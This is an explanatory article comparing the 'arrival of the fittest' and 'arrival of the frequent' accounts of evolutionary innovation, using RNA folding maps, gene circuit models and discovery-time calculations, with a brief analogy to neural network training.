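# Arrival of the fittest versus arrival of the frequent in evolution and in neural network training

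## How new traits first appear

"Arrival of the fittest" and "arrival of the frequent" are two accounts of how new inherited traits become available to natural selection. Natural selection spreads useful traits because organisms that have them leave more offspring than others. It works only on existing differences, and these come from mutations, which are random changes in the inherited material. During the twentieth century, biologists worked out the mathematics of how a trait spreads once some individual has it. Both accounts try to explain how the first such individual arises, which that mathematics leaves out.

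### A borrowed phrase

The best-known statement of the problem comes at the end of Hugo de Vries's *Species and varieties, their origin by mutation* (1905), a book of lectures that the Dutch botanist gave at Berkeley in 1904. De Vries wrote that natural selection "may explain the survival of the fittest" but "cannot explain the arrival of the fittest". He credited the line to the American botanist J. Arthur Harris, who had quoted it from memory, without naming a source, in a 1904 review of de Vries's work in the monthly magazine The Open Court. In *Whence “Arrival of the Fittest”?*, published by the National Center for Science Education, the center's Glenn Branch traces the line to an 1887 book on Darwinism and ethics by the philosopher Jacob Gould Schurman.

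The line about the "arrival of the fittest" suited de Vries's theory that new species arise in sudden steps and that selection can only improve what is already there. Harris's review offers sugar beet as evidence. Breeders had roughly doubled its sugar content in half a century, but most of the gain came in the first few years, and afterwards it took very strict selection just to hold the level. The theory of sudden steps did not last. Andreas Wagner, an evolutionary biologist at the University of Zurich, took the title of his 2014 book *Arrival of the Fittest* from the de Vries line. He judges that the theory's supporters were wrong about most evolutionary change, which is gradual, but right that the real mystery was how new traits are created. Selection, he writes, "can preserve innovations, but it cannot create them", and the book proposes an explanation of what does.

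In the same year, the physicists Schaper and Louis (2014) published *The arrival of the frequent*. In the closing paragraph they quote de Vries and reply that the fittest may never arrive, because more common traits appear first and take over. They are responding to the old line rather than to Wagner's book, which they do not cite, although they build on his earlier research.

"Arrival of the fittest" can mean either Wagner's theory or something close to its rival. *Misrepresenting biases in arrival*, by Cano, Couce and colleagues, uses the phrase as another name for the effect of biased arrival and cites Schaper and Louis as an example of that effect. "Robustness account" (for Wagner's view) and "frequency account" (for the view of Louis and his colleagues) are safer labels.

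### RNA strands of twelve letters

A genotype is the inherited sequence, and a phenotype is the trait it produces, on which selection can act. The genotype-phenotype map assigns a phenotype to every genotype. Nobody can write down this map for a whole organism, but a computer can list all of it for short strands of RNA, a chemical relative of DNA with the four letters A, C, G and U.

A strand of RNA folds back on itself when letters at different places along it pair up: G with C, A with U or, more weakly, G with U. A program computes the pattern of pairs with the lowest free energy, and that pattern, the secondary structure, counts as the strand's shape. The shape is a reasonable phenotype because an RNA molecule's function depends largely on its shape.

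Aguirre, Buldú and colleagues (2011), in *Topological Structure of the Space of Phenotypes*, folded every possible strand of 12 letters. There are 4^12 of them, or 16,777,216. About 85% do not fold at all, and the remaining 2.45 million fold into just 57 shapes. (The count can shift by one or two with the version of the folding program.)

In the strand GGGAAAACCCAA, the three Gs pair with the three Cs, and the four As between them form a loop. Biologists write this shape as `(((....)))..`, with a bracket for each paired letter and a dot for each unpaired one. Changing the fifth letter, which is in the loop, from A to U is a neutral mutation because all three pairs stay in place and the shape is the same. Changing the second letter from G to A is not neutral. A does not pair with C, so the middle pair breaks, and the rest of the stem is too weak to hold the strand closed. *Evolutionary Dynamics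 and Optimization* states the general rule that a strand can still form its old shape after a change at an unpaired position, though another shape may now have lower energy. After a change at a paired position, the strand can usually no longer form it.

A phenotype's neutral set is all the genotypes that produce it. A neutral network is a part of that set in which any member can be reached from any other through single mutations that each preserve the phenotype. (Usage varies. Aguirre and colleagues call the whole set a network and its connected parts subnetworks, and Wagner prefers "genotype network".) Most neutral sets of 12-letter strands contain several networks. The 57 shapes have 645 networks in total, and only two shapes have just one. One reason for the splits is that no single mutation can turn a G–C pair into a C–G pair. Both letters have to change, and the first change breaks the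 pair.

The sets also differ enormously in size. Phenotype frequency, F_p, is the share of all genotypes that produce phenotype p, and the counts of Aguirre and colleagues give these values for a few of the shapes:

| Shape | Genotypes | F_p | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(((....)))..` (most common) | 218,567 | 0.013 | 16 |
| `((((....))))` | 117,253 | 0.0070 | 21 |
| `((........))` | 2,208 | 0.00013 | 1 |
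| `(.(.....).).` (rarest) | 54 | 0.0000032 | 1 |

The most common shape has about 4,000 times as many genotypes as the rarest. Ten of the 57 shapes account for 59% of the strands that fold, while the ten rarest together account for 0.1%. This unevenness, called phenotype bias, is mild here compared with longer strands.

F_p describes the map as a whole. A population, though, sits somewhere in particular, and what it can produce next depends on its surroundings. A 12-letter strand has 36 neighbours, since each of the 12 letters can change into three others. The local frequency φ_pq is the average share of these neighbours that have phenotype p, taken over all genotypes with phenotype q:

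φ_pq = (average number of neighbours with phenotype p) / 36

Schaper and Louis studied a neutral network of 1,932 strands that share a shape q. Around this network, the local frequency of a shape called p1 is 0.067, and that of another, p2, is 0.0015. An average strand in the network therefore has between two and three neighbours with shape p1, while there are about five neighbours with shape p2 for every hundred strands. In RNA, local frequencies roughly follow global ones, but there are exceptions, some of them drastic. For instance, no single mutation leads from p1 to p2, so the local frequency of p2 around the p1 network is zero.

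Setting p equal to q in the same formula gives robustness, the share of single mutations that leave the phenotype unchanged. A folded 12-letter strand has on average 16.7 neighbours with the same shape, so its robustness is a little under one half. If the folding strands were scattered at random among all 16.8 million strands, each would have only about five folding neighbours of any shape, so genotypes with the same phenotype evidently cluster.

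In a population of a thousand strands that all have shape q and copy themselves with occasional errors, the discovery time T_p is the number of generations until the first copy with shape p appears. If that copy's descendants replace all the other strands, p has reached fixation. Discovery does not guarantee fixation, because most new variants, even useful ones, die out by chance while they are still rare. But a phenotype must be discovered before it can reach fixation, and the frequency account depends on that order.

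### The two accounts

The robustness account arose from the problem of how evolution could find working proteins among so many possible sequences. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in twenty kinds, so a chain of a hundred has more than 10^130 possible sequences. Wagner's book compares this with an estimated 10^90 hydrogen atoms in the universe. If only one sequence could do a given job, blind mutation would never find it. According to *From genotypes to organisms* (Manrubia, Cuesta and colleagues, 2020), the biologist Frank Salisbury raised this problem, and John Maynard Smith answered it by suggesting that working proteins form a connected network, so that evolution can pass from one to the next without going through useless ones. *The molecular origins of evolutionary innovations* (Wagner, 2011) extends this idea to a general mechanism. Because phenotypes are robust, a population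 can drift along a neutral network and change its genotypes a great deal while keeping the trait it depends on. Different places on the network have different neighbours, so the population meets new phenotypes that were out of reach where it started.

Wagner supports the argument with thought experiments. If the genotypes for a trait were isolated from one another, a population could not move among them. If they formed a network confined to one small region, most new traits would be inaccessible, and if every point on the network had the same neighbours, drifting along it would bring no additional traits within reach. In an interview for World Science Festival's *Smart Reads*, he compares the situation to a vast library without a catalogue, where stepping onto a meaningless text is fatal. Readers can explore it only because many different texts mean the same thing and lie one step apart.

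On the frequency account, even phenotypes within reach of mutation differ in how long they take to appear. Mutations lead to phenotypes roughly in proportion to the number of genotypes that produce them, so rarer phenotypes take longer. A common phenotype can appear many times, and reach fixation, before a rarer and fitter one has appeared once. In simulations by Schaper and Louis, the shapes p1 and p2 were both fitter than the starting shape q, and p2 was the fitter of the two, but p1 was still much more likely to take over the population. Once it had, no single mutation could produce p2, and the population would first have had to pass back through a less fit shape.

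A fitness advantage does nothing for a variant that no individual carries yet. As Cano and colleagues write, "Mutation samples from the possible, selection from the actual." An old argument in evolutionary theory holds that differences in fitness should swamp differences in how often mutations produce each variant, because a fitter variant outgrows its competitors exponentially. Manrubia and colleagues, who include Louis, name this argument as one reason biologists long paid so little attention to variation. The argument is sound when all the variants are present at once, but it fails when one of them has yet to appear.

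The two accounts have much in common. Schaper and Louis open their paper with a list of properties that known genotype-phenotype maps share. The first two, that many genotypes produce each phenotype and that neutral drift brings new variation within reach, are Wagner's premises, and the paper cites his work for them. The last is that genotypes have a skewed distribution over phenotypes. Wagner's robustness account is compatible with this skew but does not depend on it, since his mechanism would also work if all neutral sets were large and equal in size.

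### Where they part

What separates the accounts is, to begin with, the network whose size matters. In Wagner's mechanism a population benefits from the extent of the network it already lives on, because a wide network borders on many different phenotypes. In the frequency account the important size is that of the neutral set on which a mutation lands. A little arithmetic shows how different these are. Every mutation from q to p has a reverse that leads from p to q, so the links between two neutral sets are equally many from either side:

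N_q × φ_pq = N_p × φ_qp

Here N_q and N_p are the sizes of the two sets. A mutation is therefore more likely to lead from a small set to a large one than the reverse, by a factor equal to the ratio of their sizes. For the first and third shapes in the table, that factor is about 99 if any mutations connect them. Mutations from a large set may lead to a greater variety of phenotypes, but each rare phenotype then accounts for only a small fraction of those mutations.

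The two effects can both be real, and they concern different comparisons. Researchers can test whether extensive networks help innovation by comparing populations on large and small networks and counting the different phenotypes each produces. To test whether frequency decides what evolves, they can start from a single network and see which of the neighbouring phenotypes appear first. Evidence from nature seldom separates the two effects, and size and robustness tend to go together. Aguirre and colleagues found that the average number of neutral neighbours grows with the logarithm of a network's size. If the RNA shapes found in living cells turn out to have very many genotypes, that would be consistent with either account.

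The other disagreement is over whether access through neutral networks is enough to make evolution's search quick, or whether the search is quick only for phenotypes that are common anyway. Wagner does take time into account, since his argument began with a search too large for the age of the Earth. But a count of the phenotypes that border on a network treats p1 and p2 equally, although a mutation from q is about 45 times as likely to produce p1 as p2. With unlimited time and a stable environment, a population would find every phenotype bordering its network, and the count would be a fair guide to what evolution can do. If the environment changes again or a rival trait reaches fixation before a rare phenotype appears, it makes no difference that the population could have reached that phenotype.

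A similar question arises in machine learning. A neural network's behaviour depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its weights, and gradient training changes them in small steps that reduce the network's errors on a set of examples. Many settings of the weights compute the same function, meaning they give the same output for every input. For example, swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, changes the list of weights but none of the outputs. Different functions can also fit the training examples equally well but disagree on new cases, so the network's outputs on those cases can depend heavily on which function training reaches first. If some functions have vastly more weight settings than others, training may reach them early for the same reason that common RNA shapes appear early. Or it may matter more how the settings connect and where training can move from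 its current point. Unlike mutations, gradient steps follow the slope of the error, which could weaken or remove either effect.

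## Robust neutral networks as a source of new traits

A mutation that has no effect when it occurs can still change the effects of later mutations. Wagner (2005), in *Robustness, evolvability, and neutrality*, illustrates this with a folded RNA strand in which a C at one position can change to a G without altering the strand's shape. Afterward, some positions that could mutate without altering the shape no longer can, others now can, and changing a certain A to a G elsewhere alters the shape differently than it would have before. Wagner argues that biologists should therefore stop treating neutrality as a fixed property of a mutation, because a mutation that is neutral in one environment and genetic background may have an effect when either changes.

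The robustness account requires such changes to accumulate as a population drifts along its neutral network, while selection removes mutants that leave it. The genotype-phenotype map determines whether real networks extend far enough for this and whether their surroundings vary enough. The first map examined in this way was that of RNA.

### From RNA to gene circuits and metabolism

In *From Sequences to Shapes and Back* (1994), Peter Schuster, Walter Fontana and colleagues combined a folding program with its inverse, which searches for strands that fold into a given shape. The strands they found for a given shape were scattered across the whole space of sequences, and chains of single neutral changes linked strands across that space. They also found that every common shape can be reached from any starting strand with far fewer mutations than the strand has letters.

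In the paper that introduced neutral networks, Schuster and colleagues also found relatively few common shapes and many rare ones. The frequency account is based on this observation. *Model genotype–phenotype mappings and the algorithmic structure of evolution* gives figures for strands of 30 letters made only of G and C. Among these, 10.4% of the shapes have more strands than the average shape, and over 93% of all strands fold into them.

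Wagner, with the physicists Stefano Ciliberti and Olivier Martin, looked for similar networks in gene circuits, which are groups of genes whose proteins switch one another on and off, for instance in a growing embryo. In their model each gene is either on (+1) or off (−1). The genotype is a table of numbers w_ij, each giving the influence of gene j on gene i: positive if j activates i, negative if it represses i, and zero if it has no effect. The sum of the influences on a gene sets its next state:

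S_i(t + 1) = sign( Σ_j w_ij × S_j(t) )

The circuit starts from a fixed pattern of on and off genes, and the stable pattern it settles into is its phenotype. A mutation adds or deletes one interaction.

Circuits that reach a prescribed pattern are very rare. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, counted 37,338 of them among some 63 million circuits with five genes and six or seven interactions. With 20 genes, fewer than one circuit in 100 million works. Despite this rarity, only 0.22% of the working circuits in a case with six genes had no working neighbour, compared with at least 98.8% if they had been scattered at random. A long random walk through the working five-gene circuits visited all 37,338, and in a case with 12 genes, 99.8% of the working circuits belonged to one connected network.

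The second paper by the same three authors, *Innovation and robustness in complex regulatory gene networks* (2007), examines the new phenotypes that mutations can produce from these networks. On a scale where 0 means identical wiring and 1 means completely different wiring, two random circuits with the same phenotype are more than 0.8 apart on average. In 2,210 such pairs of eight-gene circuits, an average of about 40% of the new phenotypes that a single mutation could produce occurred near only one of the two circuits. Within three mutations, the figure was 73%. But for an appreciable number of pairs, single mutations led to exactly the same phenotypes from both circuits. A handful of changes can completely randomize an RNA shape, while a circuit's wiring has to change by about half the maximum distance before most of the possible patterns have appeared. Drift therefore probably brings new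 phenotypes within reach more slowly in circuits than in RNA.

The evidence from circuits has another limit. Pinho, Borenstein and Feldman (2012), in *Most Networks in Wagner's Model Are Cycling*, found that random circuits in this family of models cycle endlessly more often than they settle. Evolutionary studies had usually treated cycling as fatal, so their neutral networks include only circuits that settle. They count a mutation that produces a rhythm as a death instead of a new phenotype, although living things use rhythmic circuits such as the daily body clock.

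Wagner's 2014 book extends the argument to metabolism, the chemical reactions by which a cell turns food into its own building blocks. A metabolic genotype specifies which of about 5,000 known reactions the organism has enzymes for. There are 2^5000 possible genotypes, a number with more than 1,500 digits. The phenotype is the set of foods the organism can live on, which a computer can work out by checking whether its reactions can make every molecule the cell needs from a given food. Wagner's group started from a working metabolism, added or removed one reaction at a time, and kept only the changes that left it able to live on the same food. This produced metabolisms with most of the original reactions replaced, and different ones were one reaction change away from living on different new foods.

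### Robust sequences and robust shapes

All this leaves a puzzle. The more robust a sequence is, the fewer of its neighbours have a new shape, so robustness ought to hinder innovation. Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, answers that people had been mixing up properties of single genotypes with properties of phenotypes. He defines robustness and evolvability separately for each:

| | For one genotype | For a phenotype |
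|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Number (or share) of its neighbours that have the same shape | The same number, averaged over all genotypes with the shape |
| Evolvability | Number of different new shapes among its neighbours | Number of different new shapes among the neighbours of all genotypes with the shape |

In the right-hand column, robustness is an average over genotypes, so it need not grow when the neutral set grows. Evolvability is a running count over genotypes, so an extra genotype can raise it but cannot lower it.

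Wagner tested the definitions on RNA strands of 30 letters, each of which has 90 neighbours. For each of 75,000 shapes, he used inverse folding to find one strand, then counted its neutral neighbours and the distinct new shapes among its other neighbours. The rank correlation between genotype robustness and genotype evolvability was −0.64. When he divided the number of new shapes by the number of neighbours that had changed shape, instead of by all 90, the correlation shrank to −0.06. Robust strands have fewer new shapes around them mainly because fewer of their mutations change the shape.

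For phenotypes, the correlation between robustness and evolvability was instead positive, at +0.55, across the 25,000 most common shapes in his sample, with 100 strands for each.

Wagner's explanation starts from a comparison of neighbourhoods. For each shape he took the 100 strands and calculated

Q = (different new shapes around all 100 strands together) / (sum of the numbers of different new shapes around each strand)

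Q would be 0.01 if every strand had the same new shapes around it, and 1 if no two strands shared any. The median was 0.6, so most of the new shapes around one strand are missing around another. Inverse folding does not ensure that the 100 strands belong to one connected network, but earlier work by Martijn Huynen, and by Wagner with two co-authors, had found the same variety along neutral walks, where every step is a single mutation.

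The other part of the explanation is that neutral sets differ in size far more than their members differ in robustness. In Wagner's sample, frequencies varied 1,600-fold and the robustness of single strands only 37-fold. *The organization of biological sequences into constrained and unconstrained parts* uses a simple artificial map to show why. Suppose that each of the L positions in a sequence has two possible letters, and that a phenotype depends on l of these positions while the rest are free. The phenotype's frequency is then 2^−l and its robustness is 1 − l/L. Freeing one more position doubles the number of genotypes with that phenotype but raises robustness by only 1/L. A phenotype's neutral set can therefore grow enormously while each of its genotypes loses only a few neighbours with other phenotypes.

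### Frequency inside the measure

The figure of +0.55 depends heavily on how Wagner measured phenotype evolvability. A whole neutral set has too many neighbours to count, since even a shape that turns up once in a million random strands has about 10^12 strands. Wagner therefore counted the different new shapes around the 100 sampled strands, a number he calls U, and multiplied it by the shape's frequency f, reasoning that a larger set must border on more shapes. As a result, if two shapes have the same U but one is ten times as frequent, its evolvability score is ten times as high, regardless of which shapes surround the unsampled strands.

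Wagner also reports that robustness correlates with frequency alone at 0.64 across the same number of top-ranked shapes. If U had been the same for every shape, U × f would have ranked the shapes exactly as f does, and its correlation with robustness would also have been 0.64. The actual correlation is lower, at +0.55, so the counts of new shapes, the only part of the measure that comes from looking at neighbours, did not produce the positive correlation and if anything weakened it. The +0.55 mostly reflects the fact that common shapes are robust.

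Multiplying by frequency makes some sense, because the neighbourhoods differ so much from one another. But the number of shapes a set borders on cannot keep growing in proportion to the set's size. The formula Wagner cites gives roughly 45 million possible shapes at this length, while a set of 10^12 strands has tens of trillions of mutations leading out of it. Wagner allows for this by assuming only that evolvability rises with U × f, not that the two are proportional. Even so, the size of the advantage remains unknown. Two neutral sets of very different sizes could both border on nearly every possible shape.

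Wagner's simulations of finite populations avoid the problem because he counted the new shapes directly. He chose one shape with a frequency of about 10^−3 and another with a frequency of about 10^−6, and started 20 populations of 500 identical strands for each. In every generation, each strand mutated at one letter, and he replaced the mutants that had lost the shape with copies of mutants that had kept it. After ten generations, the populations with the common shape had an average of 2,118 different new shapes within one mutation, compared with 874 for the rare shape. The common shape is more robust, so fewer of its mutants are replaced in each generation and the population stays more varied. *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability* repeated the comparison with populations of 100 and also found that the more robust phenotype gave access to more variation.

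The result also holds beyond one pair of shapes, though weakly. Across 4,000 shapes, the correlation between a shape's frequency and the number of new shapes near its population was 0.27. In very small populations, where nearly all members are identical at any moment, Wagner counted every new shape that came within reach over 10,000 generations, and the correlation was 0.30. These correlations are better evidence for the robustness account than the +0.55, but the effect is modest, since a thousandfold difference in frequency gave about 2.4 times as many accessible shapes.

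These runs count how many shapes a population could produce, but other measures gave different results. When Wagner timed random searches for a preset target shape, the robustness of the starting shape had almost no effect on how long they took. *The Ascent of the Abundant* tests the contrary hypothesis that abundant shapes are easy to reach but poor starting points for further evolution.

### The same correlation in random maps

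If large neutral sets are both more robust and richer in neighbours, the correlation might appear in any map at all, including one with no biology in it. Wei and Zhang (2017), in *Why Phenotype Robustness Promotes Phenotype Evolvability*, show that it does. They consider a map of G genotypes, each with m neighbours, in which chance alone decides which genotypes get which of n phenotypes. If phenotype i has g_i genotypes, then on average

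robustness of i ≈ g_i / G

evolvability of i ≈ 1 − (1 / (n − 1)) × Σ_(j≠i) exp(−m × g_i × g_j / G)

Evolvability here is the share of other phenotypes that border on phenotype i. The expected number of mutations that link the sets of i and j is m × g_i × g_j / G, and the exponential is the probability that there are none. A larger g_i raises the robustness of i and makes each other phenotype more likely to border on it. Robustness and evolvability therefore rise together, and Wei and Zhang conclude that the correlation is "mathematical rather than biological".

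Wei and Zhang then examined measured maps from mouse and yeast, in which the genotypes are DNA sequences of eight letters and the phenotype is the protein that binds to them. In the mouse map, the largest connected network holds on average 81% of a protein's binding sequences. When they shuffled the map, keeping the number of sequences for each protein, that share fell to 1.2%. For most proteins, the real map had higher robustness than the shuffled one but lower evolvability. This result fits poorly with the robustness account. For a neutral set of fixed size, joining the genotypes into a network reduces the number of phenotypes that border on it, because more of the mutations lead back into the set. By this measure, variety increases with the number of genotypes, not with how connected they are.

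A network might still help by letting a population move about, which a count over the whole map does not measure. So Wei and Zhang also simulated populations of 100 individuals and recorded how many target phenotypes appeared within a time limit after a change of environment. In the mouse map, the correlation between the starting phenotype's robustness and this success rate was 0.45 with a limit of 10,000 generations. The correlation was stronger in the shuffled map, so it evidently does not require large connected networks. But these correlations only compare phenotypes within one map. To determine whether connection matters, one would need to know whether populations found more of their targets in the connected map than in the shuffled one.

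Mayer and Hansen (2017) raise a more general objection in *Evolvability and robustness: A paradox restored*, published in the Journal of Theoretical Biology. The subtitle reverses Wagner's "a paradox resolved". Mayer and Hansen generated large numbers of random maps between strings of zeros and ones. Within a single map, more robust phenotypes tended to be more evolvable, as Wagner had found. Across maps, however, those with higher average robustness had lower average evolvability. Mayer and Hansen take a map to represent one character of an organism, and its phenotypes to represent the states of that character. On this reading, a robust state may well be a good starting point for reaching other states, but a character that is robust as a whole will evolve less readily than others.

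Mayer and Hansen also object to the kind of phenotype that Wagner's measures assume. Two RNA shapes are either the same or different, so it makes sense to count the different ones. But a trait like body length has an order and a scale, so it also matters how far a mutation moves the value. Mayer and Hansen argue that robustness and evolvability tend to be negatively correlated for ordered phenotypes, and they judge Wagner's assumptions to be strict and somewhat unrealistic. Their objection limits the scope of his result but does not contradict it for RNA. Syrowatka's doctoral thesis, *Evolvability and Robustness A Paradox in Evolutionary Theory*, which includes their paper, adds a second model and concludes instead that the relationship depends on the mechanisms that shape the genotype-phenotype map.

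Wagner's claims grew stronger over time. In 2005 he wrote that neutral change "can be a key" to future innovation. By 2007 he and his co-authors had concluded that long-term innovation in gene circuits "can only emerge" where robustness connects the genotypes. His books of 2011 and 2014 present this as a general principle for molecules, circuits and metabolism. In 2008 he left open whether high evolvability is an adaptation or a by-product of selection for robustness. In *Adaptive evolvability through direct selection instead of indirect, second‐order selection* (2022), he argues that selection can favour evolvability directly when the same mutation improves both fitness and the capacity for further change.

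Innovation almost certainly needs some robustness, because a population whose genotype has no neutral neighbours can leave that genotype only through beneficial mutations. How much robustness is useful beyond this minimum depends on how populations behave.

### When robustness speeds up adaptation

Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010), in *Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation*, calculated how long a population waits for one particular phenotype. Their model replaces the full genotype-phenotype map with a few numbers. The population has N individuals, and each offspring mutates with probability μ. A mutation is neutral with probability q, so q is the robustness. Otherwise the offspring takes on one of K phenotypes accessible from its parent's genotype. These K are drawn at random from the P alternative phenotypes, and every neutral mutation brings a new draw. At first all the alternatives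 are lethal, which keeps the population on its neutral network. Then the environment changes and one of the P phenotypes becomes the fittest. The model gives the average time until that phenotype first appears, called its discovery time.

Draghi and colleagues call an individual adaptable if the newly favoured phenotype is among the K phenotypes it can reach by mutation. Robustness, q, has two opposite effects, so a population finds the favoured phenotype fastest when q is intermediate. Neutral mutations create adaptable individuals at a rate proportional to K × q / P, which increases with q, but each adaptable individual produces the favoured phenotype at a rate proportional to (1 − q) / K, which decreases with q. When q is close to zero, nearly all mutants die and the population stays almost uniform, so it may contain no adaptable individual for a long time. When q is close to one, there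 may be many adaptable individuals, but hardly any of their mutations change the phenotype.

All of this requires K to be smaller than P. If K equals P, every individual is adaptable from the start, neutral mutations bring nothing new within reach, and more robustness always means a longer wait. If K is smaller, some robustness is better than none, and the best amount increases as K/P falls. Raising the population size or the mutation rate brings the waiting time closer to the simple pattern in which robustness only delays adaptation, presumably because a large or rapidly mutating population contains adaptable individuals anyway.

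RNA easily meets the condition. For strands of 40 letters, Draghi and colleagues estimated K at about 19 and P at more than 60,000. If all shapes were equally likely, a given strand would have less than one chance in 3,000 of bordering on a given shape. The basic model assumes that a neutral mutation replaces all the accessible shapes, but in RNA it replaces only about 30% of them. Correcting the model for this did not remove the optimum at intermediate robustness. The optimum also appeared in simulated populations of RNA strands, where the model predicted the relationship accurately.

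In real networks, some genotypes are much more robust than others. Large populations gather at the robust ones, because those leave more surviving offspring. Ciliberti and colleagues estimated that in gene circuits with 40 genes, this can raise a population's average robustness to about three times the average of its network. However, *On the networked architecture of genotype spaces and its critical effects* points out that populations leave a network mostly through its less robust genotypes, which have more links to other phenotypes. A population can thus settle in the part of its network where new phenotypes are hardest to reach. Draghi and colleagues found that their formula still gives the right waiting time in such cases if q is the average robustness of the population rather than of the network.

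The model assumes that the K accessible phenotypes are drawn with equal probability from the P alternatives, so no phenotype is more common than any other. Drift along a neutral network can therefore speed up adaptation in the model without the phenotype bias on which the frequency account relies. The expected wait is also the same whichever phenotype the new environment favours, whereas it would differ between p1 and p2, the two RNA shapes that Schaper and Louis compared, because mutation produces them at very different rates.

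## Frequent traits and the time it takes to find them

Schaper and Louis calculate how long a population takes to find a particular phenotype when the genotype-phenotype map makes some phenotypes far more common than others.

### The expected wait

Take a population of N individuals, each with a genotype of L letters, in which every letter mutates with probability μ when an individual reproduces. Everyone starts with phenotype q, and all other phenotypes are lethal, so the population stays on q's neutral network while it produces mutants. If L × μ is small, hardly any offspring carry two new mutations, and the population produces about N × L × μ mutants per generation. On average, a share φ_pq of them have phenotype p. The expected number of copies of p per generation is therefore

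m_p = N × L × μ × φ_pq

The copies appear at random, so the probability that a generation contains none is exp(−m_p), and the probability that t generations in a row contain none is exp(−m_p × t). The median discovery time is the t at which this probability has fallen to one half:

T_p = ln 2 / (N × L × μ × φ_pq)

Doubling the population or the mutation rate halves the wait for every phenotype. The formula does not include the fitness of p, and only φ_pq differs between phenotypes, so the map determines the order in which they tend to appear.

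The derivation uses a mean-field approximation, which averages over the genotypes on q's network. It assumes that every mutation starts from a randomly chosen genotype on that network and has the same chance φ_pq of leading to p. In reality, some genotypes have several neighbours with phenotype p and others have none. The average is a good approximation when N × L × μ is much greater than 1, because the population then spreads over many genotypes at once.

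### When nearly everyone has the same genotype

If N × L × μ is well below 1, mutants are so rare that nearly all individuals share one genotype. The population moves along its network only when a neutral mutant takes over. Neutral mutants arise N × L × μ × ρ times per generation, where ρ is the robustness of q, and each has a 1/N chance of taking over. The N cancels, so the population changes its genotype about once every 1/(L × μ × ρ) generations.

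In the meantime, it keeps producing the neighbours of its current genotype. With an alphabet of K letters there are (K − 1) × L of them, and each appears about once every (K − 1)/(N × μ) generations. Dividing the first time by the second gives the number of times the population produces each neighbour before it moves on:

M = N / ((K − 1) × L × ρ)

For a thousand RNA strands of 12 letters with a robustness of 0.38, M is about 73. The first copy of a neighbour is a discovery, and the other 72 or so are repeats. In the formula for the discovery time, (K − 1) × L × ρ now takes the place of N:

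T_p = ln 2 / ((K − 1) × L² × μ × ρ × φ_pq)

In this example, (K − 1) × L × ρ is about 14, so a thousand nearly identical strands explore no faster than 14 varied ones.

Schaper and Louis cover both cases by multiplying N in the original formula by a correction factor γ. This factor is close to 1 when the population is diverse, or when it has fewer members than the genotype has letters. In a large, uniform population, γ falls to (K − 1) × L × ρ / N. They have no formula for the range in between, so they fit γ to simulations. Because the same γ applies to every phenotype, it slows the whole search without changing the order in which phenotypes are found.

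*On the significance of neutral spaces in adaptive evolution* (Schaper 2012), the doctoral thesis behind much of this work, uses uniform populations to explain why Draghi and colleagues found intermediate robustness to be best. Greater robustness shortens the wait by raising ρ in the formula, but it also lengthens the wait by lowering φ_pq, which shrinks in proportion to 1 − ρ if nothing else changes. The wait is then proportional to 1/(ρ × (1 − ρ)), which is smallest when ρ is one half. Raising ρ from 0.2 to 0.5 shortens the wait by only about a third, while φ_pq can differ between phenotypes by a factor of many millions.

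### Tests on a random map and on RNA

Schaper and Louis first tested the formulas on an artificial map that meets the averaging assumption almost perfectly. They assigned all 16.8 million sequences of 12 letters at random to 58 phenotypes, whose frequencies spanned about five orders of magnitude. The neighbours of any sequence are therefore in effect a random sample of all sequences, which makes φ_pq very close to F_p. One phenotype received half of all the sequences, enough to make its neutral set a single connected network, and they started populations of 1,000 on that network. Over 100 runs at each of several mutation rates, the median discovery times followed the predictions. Fitting the results at the intermediate rate of μ = 0.0001 required a γ of 0.099.

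RNA is a harder test, because strands that differ by one letter tend to have similar neighbours. Schaper and Louis folded all 1.1 trillion strands of 20 letters and found 11,219 different shapes. They chose a large connected network of about 460 million strands that fold into the third most common shape. They followed populations of 100 on this network for 2 billion generations at μ = 0.00001.

Single mutations lead from this network to 8,639 shapes. The most frequent appeared after a median of about a thousand generations, and over 42% had not appeared when the simulations ended. The measured times span about six orders of magnitude. Schaper and Louis estimate that finding every accessible shape would take more than 10^13 generations, which would extend the range from six orders of magnitude to ten. The network has about 28 billion outgoing and internal mutations (460 million strands with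 60 neighbours each), so a shape that only one of them produces has a φ_pq of about 4 × 10^−11. With the fitted γ of 0.070, the formula gives such a shape a median discovery time of about 1.4 × 10^13 generations, which accounts for the estimate.

This value of γ is lower than the theory predicts even for a uniform population, because a neutral step in RNA replaces only some of the accessible shapes. Discovery times also differed by around a factor of ten between shapes with almost the same φ_pq. This scatter is small compared with the total range of discovery times, and the formula still ranked the shapes well.

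Global frequency predicts discovery time less reliably than local frequency does. The other 2,580 shapes have a φ_pq of zero around this network, though some of them are very common in the map as a whole. Four of the most frequent appeared during the runs, but only through double mutations, which occurred about once every 250,000 generations. In his thesis, Schaper compared the two predictors on a small network of 12-letter strands. The rank correlation between discovery time and local frequency was stronger than −0.95 at every mutation rate he tried, while the correlation with global frequency weakened to −0.71 at low rates.

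The RNA runs also show Wagner's mechanism. A single strand of 20 letters has 60 neighbours, so it borders on at most 60 new shapes, but the population found 4,933 by drifting along its network.

### A race between two shapes

The local frequency is 0.067 for p1 and 0.0015 for the fitter but rarer p2. At a mutation rate of μ = 0.001, a population of a thousand 12-letter strands produces 12 mutants per generation. On average, 0.8 of them have shape p1 and 0.018 have shape p2, so the median discovery time is about 0.9 generations for p1 and 39 for p2.

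Neither p1 nor p2 takes long to appear, but p1 usually takes over first because most new copies of even a useful variant die out. If a variant has a small advantage s over the rest of the population, a single copy takes over with a probability of about 2s. Schaper and Louis set the advantage of p1 at 0.002, so each copy has a chance of about 0.4%. On average, around 250 copies have to appear before one takes over, which takes some 300 generations at 0.8 copies per generation. By then p2 has appeared only five or six times. If p2 has twice the advantage of p1, each of its copies has a 0.8% chance of taking over, so most likely all of them have died out.

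Multiplying each shape's arrival rate by its chance of fixation gives the odds for the race as a whole:

(chance that p2 wins) / (chance that p1 wins) ≈ (φ_p2q × s_2) / (φ_p1q × s_1)

The two shapes are equally likely to win when s_2/s_1 equals 0.067/0.0015, so p2 needs about 45 times the advantage of p1. (The true figure is nearer 50, because 2s overstates the chance of fixation when s is large.)

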